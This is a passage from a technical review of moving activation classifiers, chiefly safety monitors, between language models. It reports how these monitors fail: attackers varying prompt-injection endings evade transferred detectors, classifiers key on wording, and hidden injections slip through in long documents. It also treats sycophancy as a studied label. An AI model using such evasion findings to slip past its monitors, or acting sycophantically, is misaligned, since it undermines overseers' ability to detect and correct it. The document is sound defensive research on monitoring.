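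Least squares improves further with many such pairs. Moving a classifier through a least-squares map amounts to regressing its source scores on the target's activations. With enough texts from the right domain, the result approaches the best linear prediction of those scores, and a closer fit along the classifier's direction then does mean better transfer. A rotation has no such guarantee, because it must preserve lengths and angles however many pairs there are.

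Alpman and Altun's score distillation is a regression of this kind. It did worse than the rotation with SQuAD sentences but about as well with texts from the task's domain. With the in-domain texts, it scored 0.972 for logistic regressions on deepset and the rotation scored 0.956, a difference within the margin of error. Lee and Kondor's results are consistent with this. With 500 pairs from the concepts' own datasets, least squares and the rotation scored nearly the same, and a gap appeared only at 20,000 pairs.

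The type of classifier is a less convincing explanation for the reversal. Lee and Kondor transferred logistic regressions, and with 600 SQuAD sentences the rotation's lead over ridge was smaller for logistic regressions (0.01) than for mean differences (0.03). But with 20,000 sentences it was larger for logistic regressions (0.028 compared with 0.021). The rotation is therefore the safer choice with a few hundred neutral texts, while least squares is better when tens of thousands of unlabelled texts from the monitored domain are available.

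## Which concepts carry over and which do not

A concept label can describe either a text or the model that processes it. Whether a prompt asks for something harmful depends only on the prompt, so the label stays the same when the model changes. A label for whether the model will change its answer to please the user depends on the model. The same prompt may then need a different label for the target model than for the source model, but a transferred classifier has learned only the source model's labels.

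### Input properties and sycophancy

Alpman and Altun tested both kinds of label. The table gives results for mean-difference classifiers moved by rotation between the 12 ordered pairs of their first four models. Retention on the first four tasks is the median over pairs, so it can differ slightly from the value calculated using the two AUROC columns.

| Task | What the label describes | Transferred | Native | Retention |
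|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | The prompt is harmful | 0.978 | 0.980 | 99.5% |
| XSTest | The prompt is unsafe | 0.970 | 0.976 | 98.8% |
| MATH-500 | The problem is hard | 0.776 | 0.787 | 94.6% |
| TruthfulQA | The answer is true | 0.824 | 0.873 | 85.6% |
| Sycophancy | The model changes its answer | 0.707 | 0.781 | 74% |

Retention on TruthfulQA falls to 74% when measured against a native logistic regression, which is more accurate there than a native mean difference. A model can represent an answer as true only if it has learned the relevant fact, so differences in knowledge between the models may explain part of the loss.

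Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. The models answered two-option questions about 32 claims, with the user's opinion stated in the prompt. A prompt counted as positive if the model switched its answer to match that opinion. The 300 training prompts and 300 test prompts had no claims in common. Logistic regression classifiers lost far more in transfer than mean-difference classifiers, falling from 0.822 to 0.624, a retention of 39%.

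### Label disagreement and loss of direction

A transferred sycophancy classifier can fail because the two models give in on different prompts, or because the map gives the classifier a poor direction in the target. To separate these causes, Alpman and Altun compared four AUROCs:

- A is the source classifier's score on the source's activations, judged by the source's labels.
- B is the same classifier's score on the same activations, judged by the target's labels.
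- C is the transferred classifier's score on the target's activations, judged by the target's labels.
- D is the native classifier's score on the target.

The total loss then splits into three parts:

D − C = (D − A) + (A − B) + (B − C)

D − A measures how much easier the target's behaviour is to predict than the source's. It averages zero here because every model is the source as often as it is the target. A − B measures the drop caused by disagreement between the models, since only the labels change between A and B. B − C measures the drop caused by moving the direction, since only the activations and the map change between B and C.

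The split was computed on all 300 test prompts and on a subset of opposed prompts, in which the user's opinion contradicts the answer either model would otherwise give.

| Prompts | Classifier | A | B | C | Lost to labels | Lost to direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed | Mean difference | 0.913 | 0.800 | 0.798 | 0.113 | 0.002 |
| Opposed | Logistic regression | 0.907 | 0.715 | 0.527 | 0.193 | 0.188 |
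| All 300 | Mean difference | 0.781 | 0.758 | 0.707 | 0.023 | 0.051 |
| All 300 | Logistic regression | 0.822 | 0.695 | 0.624 | 0.126 | 0.071 |

On the opposed prompts, two models behaved the same way 69.8% of the time. Much of this agreement is what chance would produce. Cohen's kappa corrects for that by dividing the agreement above chance by the largest possible agreement above chance:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

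With an observed agreement of 69.8%, the reported κ of 0.26 implies a chance agreement of about 59%, since (0.698 − 0.59)/(1 − 0.59) is 0.26. The disagreement accounts for 98% of the loss on the opposed prompts for mean-difference classifiers. A better map would not have helped, because the classifier predicted the target model's behaviour as well from the target's activations as from the source's.

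That conclusion doesn't extend to the other rows. Half of the logistic regression's loss on the opposed prompts came from its direction. On all 300 prompts, direction accounted for 69% of the mean difference's loss, although the 95% interval for the loss from direction runs from 0.001 to 0.101 and the interval for label disagreement includes zero. The data show that label disagreement can cause most of the loss, but four models and 32 claims are too few to establish its usual share.

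Behavioural classifiers can still transfer well when models behave alike. Sadeghi and Becker's classifiers for whether a model is unable to answer a factual question transferred well, probably because models of similar size lack many of the same facts. Running both models on the same prompts would show beforehand whether they behave alike, but it would also produce labels for the target model, which could be used to train a native classifier instead.

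### Five safety classifiers moved from Qwen to other models

Some concepts transfer much better than others, even when the label describes only the text. Lee and Kondor trained logistic regressions on Qwen2.5-7B for five concepts. The toxicity and jailbreaking labels came from real chat messages, the harmful-content labels from the BeaverTails dataset, the sentiment labels from film reviews, and the moderation labels from an OpenAI dataset. They moved the classifiers to four trained models and one untrained network without using labels from the targets. The entries are AUROCs.

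| Concept | Source | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Mistral-7B | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.926 | 0.838 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.772 | 0.781 | 0.793 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.974 | 0.967 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.836 | 0.857 | 0.867 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

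The sentiment classifier's score fell by less than 0.01 on every trained target, including Mistral, which comes from a different developer. The harmful-content classifier scored below 0.80 on every model, including its own, but transfer lowered its score by at most 0.02. The jailbreaking classifier was the least reliable, and its score fell by about 0.05 on the 3B and 14B models, 0.14 on the coding model and 0.31 on Mistral.

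Mistral does encode jailbreaking in a form that a transferred classifier can use. Lee and Kondor showed this by accident when they tested a restricted map, which keeps only the directions that a chosen set of source classifiers uses (the probe-visible quotient described earlier). When they removed the jailbreaking classifier from the eleven that defined the map, the map kept only the part of that classifier's weight vector that the other ten also covered, about 17% of its squared length. This part scored 0.922 on Mistral, compared with 0.669 for the complete classifier.

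The other 83% of the weight vector must therefore have caused the failure on Mistral. It had little effect on Qwen2.5-3B, where removing it changed the AUROC by 0.005. Since logistic regressions often transfer worse than mean differences, the failure may be due more to the type of classifier than to the concept. A mean-difference classifier for jailbreaking would test this, but Lee and Kondor did not train one.

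The transferred classifiers were also somewhat useful for filtering replies. For each of 461 prompts, the target model wrote eight replies and the classifiers scored their risk. The system returned the reply with the lowest score, or refused if all eight scored too high. This reduced the share of harmful prompts that received a substantive answer from 39.5% to 19.8% on Qwen2.5-3B and from 73.8% to 58.4% on Mistral. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 0.5% to 6% on Qwen2.5-3B and from zero to 5% on Mistral. These results weren't compared with those of native classifiers, so they don't show how much protection was lost in the transfer.

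### The in-span fraction

An unrestricted map can transfer classifiers for concepts that played no part in building or checking it. This is useful, but Lee and Kondor also see a danger in it. A developer might check a map on toxicity and sentiment, then use it to transfer a classifier for privacy violations. The scores may look good even though none of the original classifiers covers privacy, so the developer gets no warning that this use is new.

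They propose measuring coverage by the in-span fraction. Start with a set of source classifiers and collect every direction that a weighted sum of their weight vectors can produce. If the rows of Q are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span these directions, a new classifier with weights w has an in-span fraction of

|Qw|² / |w|²

The fraction equals cos²θ, where θ is the angle between w and the span of the set. It is 1 if the set can reproduce w exactly and 0 if w is at right angles to every classifier in the set. For example, if the set spans the first two coordinates and w = (3, 0, 4), the fraction is 9/25, or 0.36. With eleven classifiers, a random direction in Qwen2.5-7B's 3,584-dimensional activation space would have a fraction of about 11/3,584, or 0.003.

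A restricted map keeps only the covered part of w. In a synthetic test, Lee and Kondor gradually rotated a concept out of the span of five classifiers. They used Gaussian coordinates and labeled each example by the sign of its concept coordinate. Two such labels with directions θ degrees apart disagree on a fraction θ/180 of the examples, so the restricted map should have an accuracy of 1 − θ/180. The measured accuracies are within 0.01 of this.

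| Angle to the span | In-span fraction | Predicted accuracy, restricted map | Measured, restricted map | Measured, unrestricted map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.993 | 0.994 |
| 30° | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.827 | 0.995 |
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.668 | 0.994 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.508 | 0.994 |

Lee and Kondor use the term "selectivity" for the restricted map's failure on uncovered concepts. Real concepts fit this pattern less closely. The table shows AUROCs on Mistral for concepts whose own classifiers were not in the set, which had eight classifiers for the first three rows and ten for the others.

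| Concept | In-span fraction | Restricted map | Unrestricted map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy violation | 0.014 | 0.677 | 0.929 |
| Sexually explicit content | 0.020 | 0.777 | 0.903 |
| Harmful content overall | 0.124 | 0.719 | 0.768 |
| Sentiment | 0.001 | 0.490 | 0.972 |
| Toxicity | 0.181 | 0.636 | 0.926 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.170 | 0.922 | 0.669 |

As in the synthetic test, the restricted map reduces the sentiment classifier to chance, and the unrestricted map transfers it almost perfectly. Toxicity and jailbreaking have nearly the same in-span fraction, but the restricted map loses most of one and improves the other. The fraction measures how much of a weight vector the map keeps, not how much that part contributes to classification.

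### Is wider transfer a fault?

To turn coverage into a deployment rule, Lee and Kondor define a silent failure as a concept whose in-span fraction is below 0.05 but whose classifier still reaches an AUROC of at least 0.75 through the unrestricted map on all three targets they tested. Of 21 concepts, five (24%, 95% interval 5% to 43%) were silent failures with a set of eleven classifiers, six (29%) with ten and eight (38%) with five. Using the restricted map also lowers AUROC on the concepts that pass the threshold, by about 0.01 to 0.03 with eleven classifiers and 0.04 to 0.07 with five.

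One objection is that the classifiers counted as failures here all worked on three different models. A map that transfers more concepts is more useful, and a developer who followed the rule would discard working monitors. The rule is also easy to satisfy without improving anything. Computing the in-span fraction requires the new classifier's weights, so the developer already has that classifier and can add it to the set. This raises its fraction to 1 and removes the warning without changing the unrestricted map.

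Lee and Kondor would reply that a developer without target labels can't tell which transfers succeeded, and that a classifier may succeed only because its concept happens to occur alongside a covered one in the test data. Both points are fair, but the in-span fraction helps only if it predicts when an unrestricted transfer will fail, and the evidence for that is weak. Across 18 concepts, the uncovered share of the weight vector correlated strongly with the loss of AUROC under the restricted map (0.72 to 0.83), but much of that correlation arises because the restricted map deletes the uncovered share. Under the unrestricted map, the correlations were 0.07, 0.09 and 0.40, and all three intervals included zero.

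A high in-span fraction also does not guarantee that a classifier will transfer well. The jailbreaking classifier was in the original set of eleven, so its fraction was 1, but it scored only 0.669 on Mistral. The fraction depends only on weights in the source model, so it cannot be used to detect unsuitable anchor texts. It would have been the same for the map fitted on film reviews, which failed on jailbreaking. The fraction is better suited to the narrower task of checking whether the scores of existing classifiers can be combined into a classifier for a new concept.

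### Concepts that are not linear in the source

Some concepts have no linear classifier to move. The standard example is XOR, a label that depends on whether two properties differ. Suppose the source model encodes properties a and b, each equal to 1 or −1, as two separate coordinates, and the concept is that a and b are equal. Any linear classifier gives a text the score

s(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b + k

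The two texts with equal properties score k + (w₁ + w₂) and k − (w₁ + w₂). The two with unequal properties score k + (w₁ − w₂) and k − (w₁ − w₂). Both pairs are symmetric around k, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5 for every choice of weights. Lee and Kondor embedded this problem in 64 dimensions, where linear classifiers had an accuracy of 0.501 and quadratic classifiers, which also use products of coordinates, had 1.

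An affine map can't solve this problem, because it turns a linear classifier into another linear classifier. Even if the target model has a coordinate for the product ab, on which a native linear classifier would work perfectly, the source has no classifier that the map could turn into that one.

Transfer can also fail in the opposite case, where the source has a coordinate for ab and the target has only a and b. The source classifier works perfectly, but the map has to predict ab from a and b. If all four combinations are equally common, ab is uncorrelated with both properties. The best affine prediction is therefore zero for every text, so the transferred classifier gives every text the same score. The target still contains the information, because a and b determine ab, but an affine map cannot compute ab from them.

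Quadratic classifiers avoid the problem when both models encode a and b linearly. Replacing an activation with Mh + c in a quadratic formula gives another quadratic formula, so these classifiers stay quadratic under an affine map, just as linear ones stay linear. Lee and Kondor prove that the only finite-dimensional linear spaces of continuous classifiers with this property are the polynomials up to a fixed degree. However, full quadratic classifiers are large, with about 13 million weights for a model of width 5,120.

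A less demanding approach is to train one linear classifier for each property and combine their scores with a small quadratic formula. Lee and Kondor did this for policy errors, in which a model complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. On Qwen2.5-7B, a linear combination of a risk score and a refusal score reached an AUROC of 0.906, and a quadratic one reached 0.974. The linear combination presumably did better than in the XOR example because one kind of error was much more common than the other. Lee and Kondor did not transfer the combined classifier, but the usual map could transfer both of its parts because they are linear.

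### Concept or wording

High retention doesn't show that the transferred classifier detects the intended concept. Both models process the same words, so a classifier that responds to alarming vocabulary in the source model could respond to it equally well in the target. A text-only classifier trained on the same labels can be used to measure how well wording alone predicts the labels. It needs no transfer because it doesn't use either model's activations.

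In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the last-layer activations of several chat models to separate harmful requests from ordinary instructions or questions. On new prompts from the same datasets, accuracy was above 98%. But a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. On harmful prompts from other datasets, the activation classifiers often failed. One trained on Llama-3.1-8B caught 42% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and 29% of those in HarmBench, and some others caught almost none.

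Wang and colleagues tested what the classifiers had learned by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request but keep its grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o also rephrased the requests, the classifiers flagged only 0% to 17%. They had apparently learned the phrasing typical of harmful-request datasets. The classifiers also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which contain alarming words.

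These results reflect the training data more than the activations. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets and differed in style, so a classifier could separate them without detecting harm. The tests on new datasets also used a fixed threshold, so part of the drop in performance could come from a shift in scores.

Tsatsos obtained a more favourable result by training on XSTest, where both classes contain alarming words. The best text-only classifier, which used sequences of three to five characters, reached an AUROC of 0.728, 0.15 to 0.20 below the activation classifiers. On OR-Bench it scored 0.640 and trailed them by 0.03 to 0.20. At their default threshold, the activation classifiers flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions but 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. After direct transfer to the distilled models, they flagged 38% to 68% of these harmless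 prompts, although AUROC had hardly changed.

How well aligned transfer does against text-only classifiers depends on how much the test prompts differ from the training prompts. Alpman and Altun compared transferred classifiers with text-only logistic regressions, trained either on word counts or on the output of MiniLM, a small model that turns a sentence into a vector. The entries are AUROCs.

| Test | Word counts | MiniLM | Transferred |
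|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injections, same dataset as training | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| Prompt injections, deepset | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Harmful requests, JailbreakBench | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Unsafe prompts, XSTest | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.97 |

On prompts from the training dataset, counting words worked slightly better than the transferred classifier. The transferred classifier did better on the other tests, by the widest margin on XSTest, where vocabulary is least informative. It also gave no false alarms on 100 harmless prompts that contained typical attack words, compared with 22 for word counts and 43 for MiniLM, but these prompts were synthetic and real traffic may be harder. On prompt injections translated into Turkish, the transferred classifier scored 0.96, so it can't have relied on English vocabulary alone. But a multilingual version of MiniLM scored 0.97 without using the monitored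 model.

Lee and Kondor ran the same comparison on four of their five concepts. They repeated it on test sets in which the positive and negative examples had similar vocabulary.

| Concept | Word counts | Transferred to Qwen2.5-3B | Transferred to Mistral-7B | Word counts, similar vocabulary | Qwen2.5-3B, similar vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.903 | 0.952 | 0.926 | 0.706 | 0.852 |
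| Jailbreaking | 0.981 | 0.932 | 0.669 | 0.828 | 0.778 |
| Sentiment | 0.834 | 0.966 | 0.972 | 0.831 | 0.969 |
| Moderation | 0.874 | 0.836 | 0.820 | 0.725 | 0.767 |

Sentiment is the clearest case of a concept transferring as more than a set of words, since the transferred classifier kept its lead of about 0.14 when vocabulary was no help. The toxicity classifier lost 0.10 on the matched test set, so it relied partly on wording, but the word counter lost twice as much. For jailbreaking, the word counter scored higher in both comparisons. When Lee and Kondor removed every test message containing one of the 50 most telling words, no jailbreaking messages remained. A good score on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that a classifier recognises jailbreaks in general. A developer who still has the labelled messages could also use the word counter on any model.

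### Long documents and deliberate evasion

The length of the input can matter as much as the concept. Alpman and Altun trained classifiers on short prompts and tested them on 300 documents of about 3,800 tokens, some containing a hidden prompt injection. The transferred classifiers scored 0.72 to 0.76, but a native classifier trained on short prompts scored only 0.77. A classifier based on word counts and trained on long documents reached 0.84. Most of the problem came from moving from short to long text, not from moving between models, although they did not establish why. A better map between the models would raise these scores by at most a few hundredths.

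Deliberate evasion hurt transferred classifiers more than native ones. An attacker who could try 20 endings for a prompt injection reduced a transferred classifier's AUROC from 0.99 to 0.95. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the transferred classifier then caught 50% of the attacks, while a native classifier caught 83%. Combining transferred classifiers from four layers caught 64%.

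## Matching layers, and using shared texts in place of a map

An affine map connects one layer of the target model to one layer of the source model. The source layer must be the one the classifier was trained on, because the classifier works only there, but the researcher has to choose the target layer. Fitting the map can't correct a bad choice, because no map can recover information that the target model hasn't yet computed at that layer.

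### Matching by relative depth

Most experimenters match layers by relative depth, the fraction of the network that a text has passed through. If the source has L_S layers, the target has L_T and the classifier sits at source layer ℓ, the matching target layer is

ℓ × L_T / L_S

rounded down. A classifier at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, would go to layer 22 of Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36. Counting back from the output instead would give layer 24.

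Matching layers by relative depth assumes that both models reach the same stage of processing at the same fraction of their depth. The choice of fraction also affects how well classifiers transfer. Alpman and Altun used 60% for all models and repeated the main tests at 50%. For mean-difference classifiers moved by rotation, retention on harmful prompts from hh-rlhf stayed above 99%, but on TruthfulQA it fell from 86% to 59%. The native classifiers also got worse on TruthfulQA, from 0.873 to 0.808, so the earlier layer contained less of the relevant information, and a smaller share of it was common to both models.

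### Many layers to many layers

Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, let the data decide which layers correspond. Their method, MATCHA, takes the target's activations at all layers and predicts the source's activations at all layers:

1. It learns one fixed vector, called a query, for each source layer, and computes another vector, called a key, from the target's activation at each layer.
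2. The dot products of queries and keys, passed through a softmax, give each source layer a set of weights over the target's layers. The weights add up to 1.
3. It averages the target's activations with those weights. Source layer 20 might receive 0.2 of target layer 21, 0.5 of layer 22 and 0.3 of layer 23.
4. A single matrix, shared by all layers, and a small neural network carry each average into the source's coordinates, where the old classifier scores it.

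Relative-depth matching is the special case in which each source layer puts all its weight on one target layer. MATCHA is not an affine map, because its layer weights change with the prompt and its last step includes a neural network. The classifier therefore can't be converted into a single set of weights for the target.

Sudakov and colleagues trained MATCHA on prompts from LIMA, a set of about 1,000 varied instructions, for all 42 ordered pairs of seven chat models from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 families. They then transferred classifiers that predict whether a model's answer to a trivia question is correct. The table gives AUROCs for MATCHA and two versions of relative-depth matching. One, Command-V, fits a separate linear regression for each pair of layers. The other keeps MATCHA's shared matrix and network and changes only the layer matching.

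| Where the classifier comes from | Command-V | Relative depth, shared matrix and network | MATCHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model as deep as the target | 0.589 | 0.646 | 0.683 |
| A shallower model | 0.605 | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| A deeper model | 0.601 | 0.664 | 0.693 |

The last two columns isolate the effect of layer matching. Learned matching added about 0.03 to 0.04 in two of the groups but only 0.004 in the third, less than the variation between training runs. Replacing Command-V's separate regressions with the shared matrix and network made a larger difference, of 0.05 to 0.06, so how the features were mapped mattered more here than how the layers were matched. All the scores are low, and Sudakov and colleagues give no native scores for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from the transfer and how much from the difficulty of the task.

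The learned weights mostly lie in a band around the relative-depth line, which supports relative depth as a first approximation. The mapped activations matched the true ones less well when each source layer could use only its most heavily weighted target layer. Sudakov and colleagues also suggest that the best correspondence between layers may vary between prompts, since versions of MATCHA trained with fixed weights did worse.

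One of their checks weakens that suggestion. They trained MATCHA as usual and then froze its weights at their average over held-out prompts. The frozen version had the lowest reconstruction error of ten methods on 21 of the 42 pairs, compared with 15 for MATCHA itself, but on a few pairs its error was about three times as high.

### Describing a text by its distances to other texts

Bakker and Louizos avoid fitting a map at all. They choose k anchor texts and describe every other text by k numbers, its angular distances to the anchors. If h is the text's activation and aᵢ is the activation of anchor i in the same model, coordinate i is

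arccos( h·aᵢ / (|h| |aᵢ|) )

The classifier is a logistic regression on these k numbers. To use it on a new model, one runs the same anchor texts through that model and measures distances to their activations. This no longer requires the source model, whereas fitting a map requires the source model's activations on the anchor texts.

Suppose a source model with two-dimensional activations maps three anchors to A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, 0), and maps a text to (2, 1). The table shows the text's coordinates in this model and in three possible target models, each of which transforms the activations of the anchors and the text in the same way.

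| Target's activations | Text | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the source's | (2, 1) | 27° | 63° | 153° |
| Rotated by 90° and doubled | (−2, 4) | 27° | 63° | 153° |
| Shifted by (3, 0) | (5, 1) | 11° | 7° | 11° |
| Second coordinate tripled | (2, 3) | 56° | 34° | 124° |

Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling leave the distances unchanged. A shift alters them because they depend on angles, which depend on where the origin is. After this shift, the distances no longer distinguish A from C. Subtracting the anchors' average activation from every activation would undo the shift exactly. No equally simple correction undoes the unequal stretch in the last row, so anchor coordinates aren't preserved under a general affine change.

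A short calculation shows how they go wrong. Take the cosines themselves as coordinates instead of the angles, which for angles near 90 degrees is almost the same up to sign and scale. A classifier with weights c₁ to c_k then gives the score

Σ cᵢ (h·aᵢ) / (|h| |aᵢ|) = (1/|h|) h · (Σ cᵢ aᵢ/|aᵢ|)

Apart from the division by |h|, this is a linear classifier on activations, and its weight vector is a weighted sum of anchor activations. On the target model, the sum keeps the same weights but uses the target's anchor activations. If these are the source's anchor activations multiplied by a matrix B, the weight vector is also multiplied by B, ignoring changes in the anchors' lengths. This is the correct way to transfer a steering vector, but a classifier's weight vector needs to be multiplied by the inverse transpose of B.

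In the last row of the table, a classifier's weight on the second coordinate should fall to a third of its value, but summing the anchors triples it. The two rules agree for rotations, but for other maps, using the wrong one can ruin a classifier, as Sadeghi and Becker's tests on Gemma showed.

Bakker and Louizos also avoid having to choose a layer. Their main version joins the activations from all layers into one long vector, with 131,072 entries for Llama-3.1-8B, and measures angles between these vectors. Models with different depths and widths still produce k coordinates each. Rotating each layer separately doesn't change the angles, but scaling the layers by different factors does, because the layers with the longest activations dominate the angle. Versions that used a single layer, chosen on the source models' validation data, did not consistently do better. The two versions tied on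 one safety dataset, and on the other the all-layer version scored 0.836 and the single-layer version 0.820.

### Transfer across families and sizes

Bakker and Louizos used six chat models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families for multiple-choice questions and for flagging unsafe replies. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B and Gemma-3-12B to predict whether a solution to a mathematics problem would be correct. Each model served in turn as the target. The anchors came from each task's training data, with 300 for multiple-choice questions and for mathematics, and 600 for safety.

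The table shows AUROCs for predicting which of two options is correct in the first three rows, and for safety and mathematics in the others. For each target, Bakker and Louizos chose the source whose classifier had worked best on the other source models, which requires no labels from the target. Retention is relative to native classifiers on anchor coordinates.

| Dataset | Native, raw activations | Native, anchor coordinates | Transferred | Retention |
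|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 | 59% |
| MMLU | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 | 100% |
| SciQ | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 100% |
| BeaverTails (safety) | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 | 81% |
| Toxic-chat (safety) | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 | 90% |
| MATH-500 | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 | 88% |

Bakker and Louizos summarise these results as retention of at least 85%. That holds for the average over each kind of task: 99% for predicting the option a model will choose, 91% for predicting the correct one, 88% for mathematics and 85% for safety. It also depends on choosing the source well. The BeaverTails classifiers averaged 0.811 over all sources, a retention of 69%.

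The drop in performance from transfer was larger at a fixed false-alarm rate. When 10% of safe replies were flagged, the transferred classifiers detected 64% of unsafe replies on BeaverTails and 53% on Toxic-chat, compared with 82% and 66% for native classifiers on anchor coordinates.

Most of the loss on TruthfulQA came from one target, Llama-3.2-3B, on which the classifiers from all five other models performed near chance. This model chose the correct answer out of two only 56% of the time. Across all the question datasets, classifiers transferred better to targets that answered more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Llama-3.2-3B's native classifier still worked well, so its activations did contain a signal, but in a form that the other models' classifiers could not use.

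A test on three Llama models of different sizes gave the same pattern. The classifiers predicted the correct answer to MMLU questions.

| Classifier from | On the 1B model | On the 8B model | On the 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B model | 0.682 | 0.865 | 0.948 |
| 8B model | 0.512 | 0.873 | 0.953 |
| 70B model | 0.505 | 0.760 | 0.960 |

The classifier trained on the 1B model did far better on the 70B model than on its own model, and nearly as well as the classifier trained on the 70B model itself. This is possible because the labels are the correct answers, which are the same for every model. The 1B model's activations separate right from wrong options poorly, but well enough to find roughly the right weights, and the 70B model's activations separate them much better. A developer could therefore train such a classifier on a small model, with less compute, and use it on a large one. The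 70B model's classifier did no better than chance on the 1B model.

Bakker and Louizos then tested transfer to OLMo-3-7B, Gemma-3-12B and GPT-OSS-20B, which were outside the original pools. On the question datasets, transfer was as good as before or better. On Toxic-chat, the scores were 0.876, 0.726 and 0.669, respectively. The BeaverTails scores for these models are not very informative, because only 1% to 5% of their replies were unsafe and each test set had about 200 replies.

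For mathematics, GPT-OSS was the only new model, and transfer to it failed. The transferred classifiers scored 0.524 to 0.531, while classifiers trained on GPT-OSS's own anchor coordinates scored 0.785 to 0.787. GPT-OSS clearly represents whether its solution is going well, but that representation relates to the anchors differently than it does in the other models.

Bakker and Louizos note that GPT-OSS was the only model in the mathematics tests that routes each token through a few of many specialised subnetworks, and that they can't separate the effect of this from that of its other differences. It also ran with its reasoning mode on. The classifier was applied to the first 128 tokens it generated, which may therefore have been a different kind of text from the other models' solutions.

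None of the label-free measures tested reliably predicted such failures. How closely two models agreed on the distances between anchors correlated only weakly with how well safety classifiers transferred between them (0.15 to 0.27, depending on the measure of transfer). On the question datasets, 100 anchors worked about as well as 400.

Classifiers could also be transferred without knowing which anchors corresponded. Bakker and Louizos hid the identities of 600 anchors and matched them across models using only the distances among them. They recovered 21% of the matches, compared with 0.16% expected by chance. Classifiers applied through this partly wrong matching scored 0.790, versus 0.832 with the correct one. Recovery was much higher within a model family than across families (47% versus 5% on Toxic-chat).

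### A fitted rotation against anchor coordinates

Alpman and Altun compared anchor coordinates with a fitted rotation and got a much less favourable result. They reimplemented the all-layer version and tested both methods on their 30 model pairs and four main tasks, using the same 600 SQuAD sentences as anchors.

| Method | Classifier | AUROC | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Mean difference | 0.878 | 94% |
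| Rotation | Logistic regression | 0.820 | 76% |
| Anchor coordinates, all layers | Mean difference | 0.706 | 51% |
| Anchor coordinates, all layers | Logistic regression | 0.712 | 52% |
| The same, each layer scaled to equal length | Logistic regression | 0.735 | 57% |
| Anchor coordinates, one layer | Logistic regression | 0.748 | 57% |

In pair-by-pair comparisons, the rotation led by a median of 0.11 with logistic regression and 0.19 with mean differences. Native classifiers on these coordinates scored 0.75 to 0.98, so the reimplementation appears sound, and the loss occurred when classifiers were transferred between models.

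The type of classifier affects the size of the lead but doesn't explain it. Switching from logistic regression to the mean difference improved results for the rotation but barely changed them for anchor coordinates. Unequal layer lengths don't explain much either, since equalising them added only 0.02. Bakker and Louizos picked a good source for each target, while Alpman and Altun report the median over pairs, but this difference can account for a few hundredths at most.

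The anchor texts are the most likely cause. Bakker and Louizos drew theirs from the task's own data, whereas SQuAD sentences have little in common with harmful requests or mathematics problems. When the tested prompts lie far from the anchors, a difference in the models' average activations can change all the angles. This can affect Bakker and Louizos's method because, unlike the rotation, it does not centre the activations.

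Alpman and Altun saw this effect most clearly on the deepset prompt injections, using one-layer coordinates and their first 12 pairs. Logistic regressions scored 0.43 without centring, 0.61 with it and 0.85 with the rotation. But centring can't be the whole answer, because on the four main tasks it lowered the all-layer version's score from 0.712 to 0.694.

Bakker and Louizos's tests on changed data only partly support the anchor explanation. When they kept the BeaverTails anchors and moved a classifier to both a new model and Toxic-chat, it scored 0.651. Part of the loss came from the change of dataset, because the same classifier scored only 0.702 on Toxic-chat in its original model. Drawing half the anchors from each dataset did not raise the average AUROC.

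The tasks also differ in ways that favour one method or the other. Bakker and Louizos mostly tested on the same dataset they trained on, while Alpman and Altun's XSTest classifiers were trained on a different dataset. Even in Alpman and Altun's data, the rotation doesn't always score higher. On MATH-500, again over the first 12 pairs, logistic regression on uncentred one-layer anchor coordinates scored 0.80, compared with 0.74 for the rotation.

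Neither study compares the two methods using anchors from the task's own data, a comparison that would decide between them. The rotation gained 0.02 on the main tasks when Alpman and Altun gave it such anchors, so anchor coordinates would have to gain far more to match it. Until someone runs that comparison, the rotation is the better choice whenever the source's activations on the anchors are available.

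### Shared coordinates for directions, and shorter sums

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, use anchor coordinates to transfer directions as well as classifiers. Their anchors are 300 prompts from public benchmarks, and the coordinates are cosine similarities to the anchors, computed on centred activations. For each of ten contrasts, such as harmful against harmless requests or angry against joyful text, they compute the difference between the two groups' mean activations in several source models, express it in anchor coordinates and average the coordinates across models. They then get a direction for a new model by adding up that model's anchor activations, weighted by the averaged coordinates.

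With one source model, this sum can be written in terms of earlier quantities. If yᵢ and xᵢ are the centred anchor activations in the source and the target, scaled to length 1, a source direction w becomes

Σ xᵢ (yᵢ·w) = Cᵀw

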